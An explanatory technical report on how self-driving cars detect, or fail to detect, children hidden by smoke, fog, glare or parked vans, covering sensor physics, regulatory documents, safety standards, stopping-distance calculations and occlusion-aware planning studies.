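# Testing self-driving cars against obstacles their sensors cannot see: smoke, fog and hidden children

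## Hidden obstacles, self-driving systems and safety claims

Self-driving cars steer, accelerate and brake using measurements from sensors such as cameras and radar. Carmakers, regulators and campaign groups test whether these cars stop for people and objects in their path, and some of the tests hide the obstacle. In one such test a car drives itself along a closed road towards a bank of artificial smoke, and a dummy the size of a small child stands behind the smoke. If the car hits the dummy, at least three failures could explain it:

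1. The car does not detect the child, or detects it too late to stop.
2. The car does not detect that it has lost visibility, and drives on as if the road were clear.
3. The car detects the loss of visibility but does not slow down.

A car can avoid the child without detecting it if it recognises that it cannot see far and slows enough to stop within the distance it can see, as a careful driver does in fog. A collision therefore happens only if the car detects the child too late and is still travelling too fast when it does. A good test result can also be misleading. A car whose radar detects the dummy through the smoke will stop even if its software never registered that the cameras were obscured, and that weakness will matter when the radar misses someone. Another car may stop because its software mistook the smoke for a wall.

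Timings can show which failure occurred, which video of the impact rarely does. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, how long after that any alert reaches the driver, and whether the car brakes. With the same information about the smoke test, an investigator could identify the failure.

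### From sensor to brake

A self-driving system turns measurements into braking through a chain of steps. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical chain that begins with sensing and perception. Cameras record light and supply the detail that software needs to tell a child from a bollard. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar measures distance and speed from the echoes of radio waves it sends out. Detection software searches these measurements for objects and gives them labels such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, planning software chooses a path and a speed, and the control system brakes or steers.

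Hiding the child breaks this chain at its first link. If the sensors return nothing from the child, the detector has nothing to label, the predictor forecasts no step into the road, and the planner sends no command to brake, even if the brakes work perfectly. If the child comes into view late, every later step starts late too, and at 50 km/h the car travels about 14 metres during each second of delay.

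Much depends on how the software represents road it cannot see. A detector typically outputs a list of objects. An empty list can mean either that the sensors saw a clear road or that smoke blocked their view, and a planner that receives only the list cannot distinguish the two. One remedy is a map that marks each patch of road as occupied, free or unobserved. The planner can then slow the car for unobserved patches, which allows it to behave safely around a child it has not detected. The map helps only if the patches are marked correctly. If the software marks a smoke-filled lane as free, it has failed to detect its own loss of visibility, and the planner will treat the lane as clear.

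Some systems combine these steps. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a move towards end-to-end systems, which join perception, prediction and planning in a single trainable network. These systems are attractive because less information is lost between steps and fewer errors accumulate. Some of the networks plan a path without an explicit perception task. Someone running the smoke test may therefore have no intermediate output that records "no pedestrian" or "visibility poor", and would have to infer the failure from the car's speed and any warnings it gave.

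### Vans and smoke

Occlusion or an obscurant can hide a child from a car. Occlusion occurs when a solid object, such as a parked van, blocks the line of sight to a road user. An obscurant is airborne matter, such as smoke, fog, dust or spray, that weakens or scatters the signal a sensor receives. In the smoke test, no solid object blocks the line of sight from the car to the dummy, but too little usable signal reaches the sensor.

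Smoke and occlusion need different remedies. A better or different type of sensor may detect a child through smoke that defeats a camera, but no sensor on the car can see through a van. The car has to rely on its speed, its position in the lane and a reasonable assumption that someone may step out, unless it gets outside help, such as data from a roadside camera. Passing the smoke test because of good radar is therefore no evidence that a car can avoid children hidden behind vans. Likewise, a campaign group's dummy test beside a stopped school bus, which InsideEVs reported, involved no smoke and so could not show how the car copes with it.

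The area hidden behind a van shrinks predictably as the car draws level with the van's edge, whereas smoke drifts and has no clear edge. Its density can also change between test runs or during one. A car may lose visibility so gradually that there is no clear moment when its software should have reacted.

Glare can blind a camera just as thoroughly, although it fits neither definition, since low sun is not airborne matter and does not hide anyone behind a solid object. NHTSA groups it with obscurants in its letter to Tesla, which defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as airborne obscurants or light sources, that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. Engineers also use "occlusion" for dirt on a lens, and the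 letter mentions Tesla release notes from December 2024 that use the word in connection with camera cleaning. Washing the lens removes the dirt but does not help the camera see a child behind a parked van.

### Who has to brake

Whether hitting the dummy counts as a system failure depends on what the system is for. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving in its permitted conditions, without a supervising driver. The two can look alike on the road, since both may hold the lane, follow traffic and stop at lights for an hour without anyone touching the wheel.

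The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets international approval rules for driver assistance, distinguishes these systems from an automated driving system (ADS) by who is responsible for the driving. According to the regulation, only an ADS may permit the driver to disengage from driving, because only an ADS can manage every situation reasonably expected in its permitted conditions without further input from the driver. The regulation acknowledges that driver assistance may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions, and it relies on the driver to compensate. It also warns that as these systems improve, drivers are likely to trust them more and watch less closely.

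In a smoke test of driver assistance, the main failure to look for is a missed warning, because the driver can brake but has to know that the system can no longer see. For an ADS it is a missed stop, because nobody in the car has the job of braking. Two documents from July 2026 show the difference. Tesla sells its driver assistance as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In its letter, NHTSA alleges that the system fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately, and its definition of the defect does not mention stopping. Two weeks later Zoox, which operates driverless robotaxis, recalled the ADS software on 105 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox submitted, says the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes.

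The event behind that recall resembled the smoke test. On 20 June 2026 an unoccupied Zoox vehicle met heavy smoke that obscured a fire scene. Nobody had yet placed cones around the scene. The vehicle drove into it, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed. Zoox identified no injuries and found no similar event in its records. The phrase "detect and respond" combines two of the three failures, and the report's short chronology does not separate them. The hard braking suggests that the vehicle reacted to something, but only once it was inside the scene.

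Driver assistance systems still have some responsibility for braking. Regulation 171 also requires that a system which detects a risk of collision "shall aim to" avoid the collision or reduce its severity, wording that the regulation uses only for duties a system may not always fulfil. Because this duty begins only when the system detects the risk, it does little for a child the sensors have not picked up, whose protection therefore depends mostly on the warning about lost visibility.

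### Hazards with nothing broken

Suppose engineers take apart the car that hit the dummy and find that the cameras meet their specification, the wiring is sound, the software runs as its programmers intended and the brakes work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) covers this kind of hazard in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The title refers to the danger that remains when a system does what its makers built it to do, but that is not good enough. An older family of standards, ISO 26262, is of little help here because it deals with hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction.

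The standard explains such events with a causal chain. A system has an insufficiency, which may have no effect for years until a triggering condition, meaning a specific feature of a driving situation, activates it. The result is hazardous behaviour, which causes harm if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time. An insufficiency can be a limit of technical capability, and ISO's examples include the limited range of a sensor. It can also lie in the specification, as in ISO's example of a cruise control that follows too closely because the following distance was incompletely specified. In the smoke test, the camera's short range in smoke is a limit of capability. If the car detects the smoke but keeps its speed because nobody wrote a requirement to slow down, the insufficiency is in the specification, and a better camera will not fix it.

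In ISO's scheme, a car that drives at full speed into smoke it cannot see through is behaving hazardously even if no one is behind the smoke. A child's presence only determines whether harm results. A test can therefore expose the problem without a dummy by recording how fast the car enters the smoke. A record without injuries is also weak evidence of safety, since the road behind the smoke may have been empty.

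ISO works through an example of a highway driver-assistance system with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm requires three things to coincide: one condition makes the system steer wrongly, another prevents the camera from detecting inattention, and the driver is inattentive. Each may be rare, but Regulation 171's remark about growing trust gives a reason to doubt that they are independent, since drivers tend to pay less attention when a system rarely errs.

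Because the cause lies in the design, every vehicle with the same design shares it. Zoox said in its recall report that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, and the remedy was a software update that replaced no parts. A workshop inspection of any of those vehicles would have found nothing wrong. Such an insufficiency shows up only when the system meets the triggering condition, either in a test on a track or in simulation, or by chance on the road.

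### What a safety claim has to cover

No car can drive safely in all conditions, so a safety claim has to state which conditions it covers. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. A note to ISO's version of the definition says that "designed" means "specified", so an ODD is a written specification. A maker can exclude heavy smoke from the ODD, but the car may still encounter it. The car then has to recognise that it has left its ODD and respond sensibly. With driver assistance, that means telling the driver. An automated driving system may hand over to a person who has been free to look away but must stay ready to drive, or it may have to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop in a safe place. Detecting a loss of visibility therefore matters just as much when the ODD excludes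 smoke as when it includes it.

Regulation 171 addresses this problem for driver assistance by requiring the manufacturer to declare the system's boundaries and which of them the system can detect. If the system cannot detect a boundary, the manufacturer must justify to the approval authority why that does not affect safe operation. This would be hard to justify for heavy smoke without relying on the driver.

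A safety case is a document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The draft put the safety case at the centre and did not prescribe a single performance figure, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. For the smoke test, a safety case might claim that the car will not strike a pedestrian hidden by smoke. The argument might be that the car measures how far it can see and never drives too fast to stop within that distance. The evidence would be track runs in smoke of several densities, with records of measured visibility and speed. A critic can then challenge a particular step,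 for instance by asking how the car's visibility estimates compare with readings from an independent instrument beside the track.

An assurance gap is a condition that the vehicle can encounter on the road but for which there is no adequate evidence of safe behaviour. Such conditions may fall outside the vehicle's ODD. A gap is not the same as a defect, because the car may behave safely in the untested condition. A maker might have run a hundred successful tests with child dummies in clear air and a hundred more in smoke on an empty track. It would still have a gap for children in smoke, unless the safety case gives a good reason why the separate results carry over to the combination. A closed gap can also reopen when a software update changes how the car responds to smoke and the old test results no longer apply to the vehicle on the road.

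## How smoke, fog and glare affect cameras, lidar and radar

Smoke can hide a child from a camera while barely weakening a radar signal, mainly because airborne particles disturb radiation most when they are about as large as its wavelength or larger. It also matters that lidar and radar rely on echoes, so their signals cross the smoke twice, while the radiation that ordinary and thermal cameras collect from the scene crosses it once.

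### Cameras

A camera can pick out a child only if the child is brighter or darker than the background. Fog droplets deflect some of the child's light away from the lens, and they deflect daylight from the sky into it. This extra light lays the same pale grey over the child and the road, so the difference between them shrinks. Contrast falls exponentially with distance:

C = C₀ · exp(−σR)

Here C₀ is the contrast close up, R is the distance in metres and σ is the extinction coefficient, which measures how strongly the fog removes light per metre.

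Weather instruments usually report visibility as meteorological optical range (MOR), the distance over which the intensity of a light beam falls to 5% of its starting value. The World Meteorological Organization's definition, quoted in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026), also specifies a lamp of a particular colour and weights the light by the sensitivity of the human eye. Setting exp(−σ · MOR) equal to 0.05 gives MOR ≈ 3/σ. Some papers use 3.9 instead of 3, which corresponds to a 2% threshold and gives distances about 30% longer. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) uses 3.9 but labels it 5%, so visibility figures from different papers need checking before anyone compares them.

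The detection software receives an image in which the child's outline is faint. Software can increase the contrast, but this also amplifies the image noise, so it cannot recover brightness differences smaller than the noise. A detector gives each object a confidence score and drops those below a threshold, so a child who fades gradually in the image can suddenly disappear from the list of objects.

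Droplets on a camera's window can degrade its images as much as heavy rain in the air. Smith and colleagues, from the UK's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office, observed fixed targets outdoors for two years. On one October day, the camera's images lost sharpness in a downpour that peaked at 112 mm an hour. Later that day, in rain of less than 7 mm an hour, droplets on the window of the camera housing at times made the images even less sharp.

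### Lidar

A lidar pulse loses energy on the way out and on the way back, so the fraction that survives is exp(−2σR). If the MOR is 30 m and the fog weakens the laser about as much as it weakens visible light, σ is 0.1 per metre.

| Distance to child | Contrast left for a camera | Pulse energy left for a lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 61% | 37% |
| 10 m | 37% | 13.5% |
| 20 m | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 30 m | 5% | 0.25% |

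The columns measure different things, so lidar's far worse figures don't necessarily mean it is more likely to miss the child. A camera needs enough contrast to tell the child from the background, while a lidar needs an echo strong enough to trigger its receiver, and at short range the echo is much stronger than that. The lidar that Smith and colleagues describe can detect a surface reflecting 10% of the light at 220 m. In clear air the echo weakens with the square of the distance, so the same surface at 20 m returns about 120 times as much energy as the receiver needs. The fog cuts that by a factor of 55, leaving about twice the minimum.

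By the same estimate, the lidar's maximum range in this fog is about 23 m, a tenth of its range in clear air. Doubling the laser's power would add less than 3 m, because the signal weakens exponentially with distance in fog. Range also depends on how much light the target reflects. *Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) reports that a matt white car reflects about 80% of the laser light and a black one about 4%. In this fog, the estimated range is roughly 30 m for the white surface and 20 m for the black one. Real ranges may be shorter, since the calculation ignores the echo from the fog itself.

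Lidar also emits its own light, so it works in the dark. At night a camera relies on headlights, whose light must also cross the fog twice, and droplets just ahead of the car scatter much of it back into the lens. The camera records this scattered light in the same pixels as the light from a child. A lidar can separate the two by arrival time, because an echo from fog 2 m away returns after about 13 billionths of a second and one from a child 20 m away returns after about 133. Many lidars can also record several echoes from one pulse, so they can detect a weak echo from the child even when the fog returns a stronger one.

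This only helps if the software keeps the right echo. Each droplet returns a little light, and near the sensor, where the pulse is still strong, these returns can add up to a peak that looks like an object. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo may then report the fog's echo and discard the child's. In *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with three densities of simulated fog, dense fog adds false points close to the lidar and sharply reduces its usable range. *Fog-FWL* (2026) recorded the full waveform of returning light with artificial fog in front of vehicles, and found that conventional peak detection discards most object returns in dense fog. Some of lidar's apparent limits in fog therefore come from its signal processing, although the recordings covered only artificial fog and nearby vehicles.

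Dust can be handled more simply. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a study of driving software on building sites, kept the last echo of each pulse and then removed non-ground points with very low intensity. Traffic cones and a mannequin behind the dust still gave strong returns, so the filter kept them. But the ground behind the dust mostly gave returns as weak as the dust's. A child in poorly reflecting clothes might also give weak returns, and the filter would then remove the child's points along with the dust.

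Lee shows that in heavy fog on a closed track, a lidar detector sometimes missed a stationary car entirely and at other times detected an object where there was only fog. It gave its usual confidence scores in both cases. A false detection could make a car brake hard unnecessarily.

Smoke also disrupts a vehicle's estimate of its own position. In an outdoor test with smoke generators, *AF-RLIO* (2025) found that a positioning method using lidar and motion sensors failed as soon as the robot met the smoke. The lidar gave poor data even when smoke only partly covered its view. In a tunnel, *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026) found that lidar positioning and mapping got worse in light smoke and worse still in dense smoke. Smoke may therefore cause a car to misjudge both where the lane is and what is in it.

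### Radar

Most modern car radars work at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of roughly 4 mm. *FogDrive* gives the size of fog droplets as about 1 to 40 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), so even the largest is about a hundred times smaller than the wavelength. Droplets that small scatter very little of the radar signal. Water absorbs some of the signal's energy, but the loss depends on how much liquid the air holds and has little to do with how far a person can see.

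Rain weakens the radar signal more, though still modestly at short range. The 2021 survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* gives a loss of about 10 decibels per kilometre at 25 mm of rain an hour. Over the 40 m round trip to a child 20 m away, the signal loses about 9% of its energy, compared with 98% for the lidar in the 30 m fog.

*FogDrive* leaves its radar data unchanged in fog for this reason, so a good radar score on that dataset cannot show that fog leaves radar unaffected. Outdoors, Smith and colleagues found that radar echoes from fixed reflectors weakened over a foggy morning even though visibility stayed about the same. They attribute the decline to water collecting on the reflectors and the sensor. Radar waves may pass easily through fog but still lose strength in a wet film on the radar's cover.

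A child is hard for radar to detect even in clear air, because the body reflects less energy than the large metal surfaces of a car. The weak echo matters less at close range. Echoes from a small object fall with the fourth power of distance, so a child at 20 m returns 625 times as much energy as at 100 m. The greater problem is that parked cars nearby return much stronger echoes. The 2021 survey reports that in heavy rain, echoes from raindrops can also degrade the signal from a target as small as a pedestrian.

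The radar can separate the child from a parked car only if they differ in distance, speed or angle. A child standing beside the car's bumper may be at almost the same distance. Radar measures speed only towards or away from itself, so a child who stands still or steps straight across the road appears to move much like the parked car. The radar then has to separate them by angle. *What Limits mmWave Human-State Sensing for Robot Perception?* (2026) describes a typical small radar, with three transmitting and four receiving antennas, whose beam is nearly 14° wide. At 20 m, that beam spans about 5 m, enough to cover both the child and the car. Larger radars have much finer angular resolution. *AF-RLIO* lists 0.25° for its forward radar, or about 9 cm at 20 m.

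Even a clear radar echo gives little information about an object's shape. The software usually receives a sparse set of points, each with a distance, speed, angle and strength, and a child may account for only a few of them. *Pedestrian Detection Techniques for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a 2026 review, identifies low spatial resolution as radar's main drawback for detecting pedestrians and the reason engineers typically combine it with cameras. If smoke has obscured the cameras, the planner may get an echo with nothing to identify it as a person.

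### Thermal and short-wave infrared cameras

Thermal cameras record heat radiation at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres. A warm child stands out against a cold road without any lighting, and the child's radiation crosses the smoke only once, on its way to the camera. *SmokeSeer* (2025), which reconstructs smoke-filled scenes from ordinary and thermal images, reports that smoke scatters very little at these wavelengths. Thermal cameras typically show the scene clearly even where dense smoke hides it from an ordinary camera. Very near a fire, however, hot smoke can also show up in the thermal image, which matters for a robotaxi arriving at a fire scene, as in the Zoox recall.

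Thermal cameras need a temperature difference between a person and the surroundings. On a hot afternoon the road may be nearly as warm as a child's clothing, and a test dummy at air temperature would be an unfair target at any time of day. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which describes a thermal detector designed to use this contrast to find young pedestrians, notes that thermal images lack colour and texture and that the available training datasets are smaller and less varied than those for colour images. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a 2026 review, also lists higher price and limited resolution as drawbacks.

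Short-wave infrared cameras work at about 1 to 2.5 micrometres and record mostly reflected light, as ordinary cameras do. Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2025), in *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions?*, placed one person and one car in a French weather chamber while the fog thickened and cleared. Across the whole fog sequence, including the clearer moments, the same detection software found 63% of the person and car appearances with the better infrared camera, 59% with an ordinary camera and 58% with a second infrared camera. In the thickest fog, both infrared cameras kept working after the ordinary one had stopped.

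Image processing had a larger effect than the choice of camera. Before the researchers adjusted the contrast, the better infrared camera's detection rate was only 45%. The software had also been trained on ordinary colour images, which put both infrared cameras at a disadvantage.

### Smoke, stage smoke, fog and dust

MOR is defined for visible light, so two clouds with the same MOR can affect a lidar or a thermal camera quite differently, largely because of particle size. Particles much smaller than the wavelength scatter little light, and scattering drops steeply as the wavelength grows. Particles several times larger than the wavelength block light of different wavelengths about equally, so switching from visible light to near-infrared helps little.

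The table gives rough particle sizes and their expected effects. Sizes vary widely, especially for stage smoke, where they depend on the fluid and the machine.

| Obscurant | Typical particle diameter | Ordinary camera | Lidar (0.9–1.55 µm) | Thermal camera (8–14 µm) | Radar (about 4,000 µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion smoke | Mostly below 1 µm | Strong loss | Strong loss when dense | Little loss, unless the smoke is hot | Negligible |
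| Stage smoke | About 1 µm to several µm | Strong loss | Strong loss | Varies with droplet size | Negligible |
| Fog | About 1–40 µm | Strong loss | Strong loss | Often substantial loss | Very small loss in the air |
| Dust | About 1 µm to over 100 µm | Strong loss | Strong loss | Substantial loss if coarse | Usually small |

The composition of the particles matters as well as their size. Soot absorbs light, while fog mainly scatters it, so black smoke can weaken a lidar pulse without returning as strong a false echo as white fog. *Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel* (Ladstaedter, Schraml and Studnicka, 2023) used hot smoke in an Austrian tunnel to compare cameras, lidar and radar for robots that support rescue teams in smoke-filled tunnels. Stage smoke is cool and consists of liquid droplets, so a car that stops for a dummy behind it might not do so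 near a burning vehicle.

Longer infrared wavelengths might let lidar reach further through some smoke and fog. In a laboratory experiment, *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) measured the shape of a steel target through dense fog with a laser in the 3 to 3.7 micrometre band. With a 1.55 micrometre system, noise completely obscured the target. The target was 1.62 m away, so the experiment supports the principle but gives little evidence that such a lidar could detect a child 20 m down a road.

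### Glare

Glare can hide a child from a camera even in clear air. Each pixel converts light into electric charge and can hold only a limited amount. Once full, it outputs its maximum value no matter how much more light arrives. If the low sun fills the pixels around a child, and enough stray light reaches the pixels showing the child to fill them too, they all appear the same white. Processing that can sometimes recover the reduced contrast in a foggy image cannot help here, because the saturated pixels all have the same value.

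A shorter exposure keeps bright areas from saturating but can make a child in the shade too dark to distinguish from image noise. Lenses and dirty windscreens worsen glare by spreading light across parts of the image that the sun does not directly cover. Headlights can cause the same problem at night. One weakness of conventional cameras listed in *Challenges of Automotive Perception Under Adverse Visibility Conditions for Automatic Driving Systems* (Ritter, 2025) is that pedestrians become invisible next to a dazzling headlight.

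Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, compared ordinary and short-wave infrared images from real drives. Ordinary cameras did as well or better in most conditions, but infrared had a clear advantage in windscreen glare and with water droplets on the glass. The researchers found these cases by searching about 100,000 image pairs for scenes where infrared did better, and kept 532. Because they selected scenes this way, their results show that the advantage exists but not how often it would occur in everyday driving.

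Lidar avoids this kind of washout because it times its own pulses. *LiDAR for Crowd Management* (2026) describes its performance as largely independent of lighting, even in direct sunlight. But Smith and colleagues warn that direct sunlight may affect lidar when the sun appears close to the target. Sunlight contains the laser's wavelength, so a receiver pointed near the sun must detect a weak echo against that background. Glare does not affect radar because radar does not use light.

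### Measured ranges for people

In *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025) filled CARISSMA, an indoor test hall in Germany, with fog, let it thin, and ran two standard detectors on images of an adult male dummy. At an industry conference, Ritter, a consultant who promotes gated cameras, showed results from real fog tests. A gated camera sends out pulses of light and opens its shutter only when light reflected from a chosen distance should return, which keeps out most of the light scattered by nearby fog.

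| Source | Visibility | Target | Sensor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fadl and colleagues | About 100 m | Adult dummy at 20 m | Colour camera | Both detectors found it |
| Fadl and colleagues | About 30 m | Adult dummy at 10 m | Colour camera | Both detectors found it |
| Fadl and colleagues | About 10 m | Adult dummy at 10 m | Colour camera | Both detectors found it |
| Ritter | 50–60 m | Pedestrians at about 30 m | Conventional camera and lidar | Not detectable |
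| Ritter | 50–60 m | Pedestrians at about 30 m | Thermal and gated cameras | Visible |
| Lee | Heavy fog, no MOR given for each run | Stationary car | Two roof-mounted lidars | First detected at 27–47 m |

The distances from Fadl and colleagues come from selected successes, so the camera's limit could be farther away. Ritter's slide covers tests from 2016 and 2024, and it is unclear which produced the 30 m result. A person described as "visible" in an image was also not necessarily detected by software. Lee's target was a car, which is larger than a person.

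Contrast alone does not seem to explain the camera results. A dummy 10 m away in 10 m visibility keeps about 5% of its contrast, and both detectors found it. Ritter's pedestrians should have kept roughly 17% to 22%, yet the conventional camera failed. Distance explains part of this, since a person three times as far away covers only a ninth of the image area. Lighting may explain more, because Ritter's scene included a dazzling headlight. The fog in the hall also drifted, so the instrument's reading may not have matched the fog between the camera and the dummy. Fadl and colleagues averaged over at least 30 seconds to reduce that error, but a moving car cannot wait that long.

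Earlier work supports the same choice of sensor. *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions* (2022) concluded that thermal cameras with fairly narrow fields of view are suitable for detecting objects in fog down to a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 13 m. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) found that fog weakened lidar far more than radar.

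None of these measurements gives a detection range for a child in smoke. Size alone would shorten the camera's range, because a 1.1 m child at 12 m looks about as tall in the image as a 1.8 m adult at 20 m. But the camera would see the closer child through less smoke and therefore with more contrast, so the child's range can't be calculated from the adult's using height alone. Measuring it would require a test with a child-sized target in the kind of smoke the car is likely to meet.

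## Safe speed where a child may be hidden behind a parked vehicle

A child who runs out from behind a parked van may be only 10 m from an approaching car when the car's sensors first have a clear view. The car can then only react by braking or steering, and the outcome depends largely on its speed at that moment. Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer crash-test programme, stages a version of this scenario on test tracks.

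### Stopping distance

A car that brakes in a straight line stops in time if

v·τ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here v is the car's speed, τ is the delay between the child coming into view and the brakes taking effect, a is the deceleration, and d is the distance to the child when the child comes into view. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to slow, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The table uses a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

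| Speed when the child appears | Distance needed to stop | Impact speed if the child is 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.5 m | No impact |
| 40 km/h | 13 m | 26 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 19 m | 43 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 26 m | 57 km/h |

The highest speed that satisfies the condition is v = √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ, or about 33 km/h for a child 10 m ahead. A car going 7 km/h faster would hit the child at 26 km/h. Braking reduces v² by the same amount each metre, so a car loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops, and the faster car hits the child before it can complete those metres.

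Faster reactions can't fully make up for speed. Halving the reaction delay to 0.25 s raises the safe speed from 33 to 39 km/h, but a car doing 50 km/h would still hit the child at 34 km/h. With the 0.5 s delay, the safe speed drops to 28 km/h on a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s².

The same formula applies when smoke limits how far away the car can detect a child. The highest safe speed is about 52 km/h if the software can detect the child at 20 m, and about 21 km/h if it can do so only at 5 m. But the car has to estimate this distance, d, from the same sensors that the smoke is degrading.

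Researchers often set up hidden-pedestrian tests by warning time instead of distance. If W is the time the car would take to reach the child at constant speed, then d = v·W, and the condition for stopping in time becomes v ≤ 2a(W − τ). One second of warning is enough at speeds up to 29 km/h, and two seconds are enough up to 86 km/h. With half a second or less, the car can't stop in time from any speed, because it spends the whole interval reacting.

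### Planning for an unseen pedestrian

Occlusion-aware planning slows the car before anyone appears. A typical planner works through these steps several times a second:

1. It finds the unobserved part of its map, for instance by tracing straight lines outward from a sensor until each one meets an object.
2. It assumes that a pedestrian may be in that region. Engineers call this imagined person a phantom, and the most demanding place to put one is usually the edge nearest the car's path.
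3. It works out everywhere the phantom could get to over the next few seconds, given an assumed top speed.
4. It limits the car's speed so that, wherever the phantom could enter the lane, the car can either stop short or has already gone past.

Suppose a car passes a parked van with a 1 m gap between them. A child walking at 1 m/s takes one second to cross the gap. If the child emerges when the car is less than a second away, the front of the car gets past first. If the car is further away, it has to stop. The hardest case is therefore when the car is exactly one second away, and it can then stop in time only if it is travelling at 29 km/h or less. A child running at 3 m/s crosses the gap in a third of a second, which is shorter than the car's reaction delay, so no speed is safe. If the car moved over to leave a 2 m gap, the limit for a running child would be about 10 km/h.

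A planner that assumed a running child behind every van would make the car crawl along any street with parked vehicles. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) accept that a car required to be completely safe may be unable to move until it has seen the whole hidden area. Designers can avoid this by assuming a lower speed for the hypothetical hidden pedestrian. Wang and colleagues' worst-case comparison planner capped that speed at 1 m/s, so it did not account for a running child.

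The probabilistic reply is to limit the chance of a collision instead of ruling one out. Wang and colleagues simulate many approaches from each position and speed, with pedestrians emerging at random times, and count how often the car gets through safely. This gives a safety probability Ψ. The designer chooses a tolerable risk ε, and the controller has to satisfy

(expected rate of change of Ψ) ≥ −α(Ψ − (1 − ε))

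where α multiplies the bracket by a constant, 0.2 in the experiments. While Ψ is above 1 − ε, the car may let it fall gradually. If Ψ drops below that level, the controller must choose an acceleration or braking force that raises it again. The condition sets a simple linear limit on acceleration, so the car can compute it quickly.

Wang and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a parked truck hid pedestrians who crossed at 1 m/s. In one set of tests, with 50 runs per method, the car started 120 m before the crossing at 6 m/s and the tolerated risk was 5%.

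| Method | Runs without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant target speed | 74% | 9.3 s |
| TransFuser, a learned driving model | 70% | 19.1 s |
| Worst-case phantom at 1 m/s | 90% | 29.2 s |
| Always slowing to a stop at the crossing | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Braking whenever any hidden risk exists | 98% | 31.4 s |
| Probabilistic controller | 98% | 23.5 s |

The probabilistic controller matched the safest alternative and took a quarter less time. The worst-case phantom planner still had collisions because its safety guarantee depends on its model of the car's motion, which was slightly wrong. The probabilistic controller avoided a collision in 98% of 50 runs, which means it had one collision, but its true collision rate could be as high as about 10%. The researchers also tested it with the same pedestrian model it used to calculate its probabilities, whereas on a real street nobody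 can give the car the correct distribution of children behind vans.

A second simulation shows how much that assumption matters. In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) gave a planner an initial probability that a pedestrian stood behind an obstacle and ran it 600 times against pedestrians who hesitated, turned back, stopped or rushed out. With an initial probability of 80%, the car collided in 5.3% of runs. The collision rate rose to 12% at 40%, 29.3% at 20% and 75% at zero. Successful runs took somewhat longer at the safer setting, averaging 8.7 s at 80% and 6.4 s at zero.

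The planner also needed a rule to maintain its belief that a pedestrian might be hidden. Software normally lowers its estimate that someone is present when it detects nobody, but this is valid only where the sensors can see. In an example without a correction for this, the planner's belief decayed to zero while the obstacle still blocked the view, and the car accelerated and hit the pedestrian. Chen and colleagues therefore reset each hypothetical pedestrian to its starting position until the car's sensors had observed that position.

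For comparison, a planner that reacted only to visible people collided in 82.2% of runs, and one that slowed to a fixed low speed near the obstacle collided in 41.3%. The fixed rule did reasonably well when pedestrians hesitated but failed in 86.7% of runs when they rushed out. These figures favour a planner that starts with a high probability that a pedestrian is hidden, though, because all five test behaviours involve a real pedestrian. Most parked vans have nobody about to step out from behind them, so the delays at those vans should also be counted when choosing the initial belief. Chen and colleagues suggest setting this belief from context, for example by raising it when a bus has stopped at a crossing.

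### OnCue: controlling when the hazard appears

Recorded traffic contains few usable tests of this kind. In *OnCue* (November 2026), Ma, Song and colleagues found that only three road users in 33,648 driving logs from a public Waymo dataset emerged from hiding into a conflict that met their criteria. Their system creates such encounters by adding a hidden pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle to the logs. It produced 13,572 valid tests with hidden vehicles alone.

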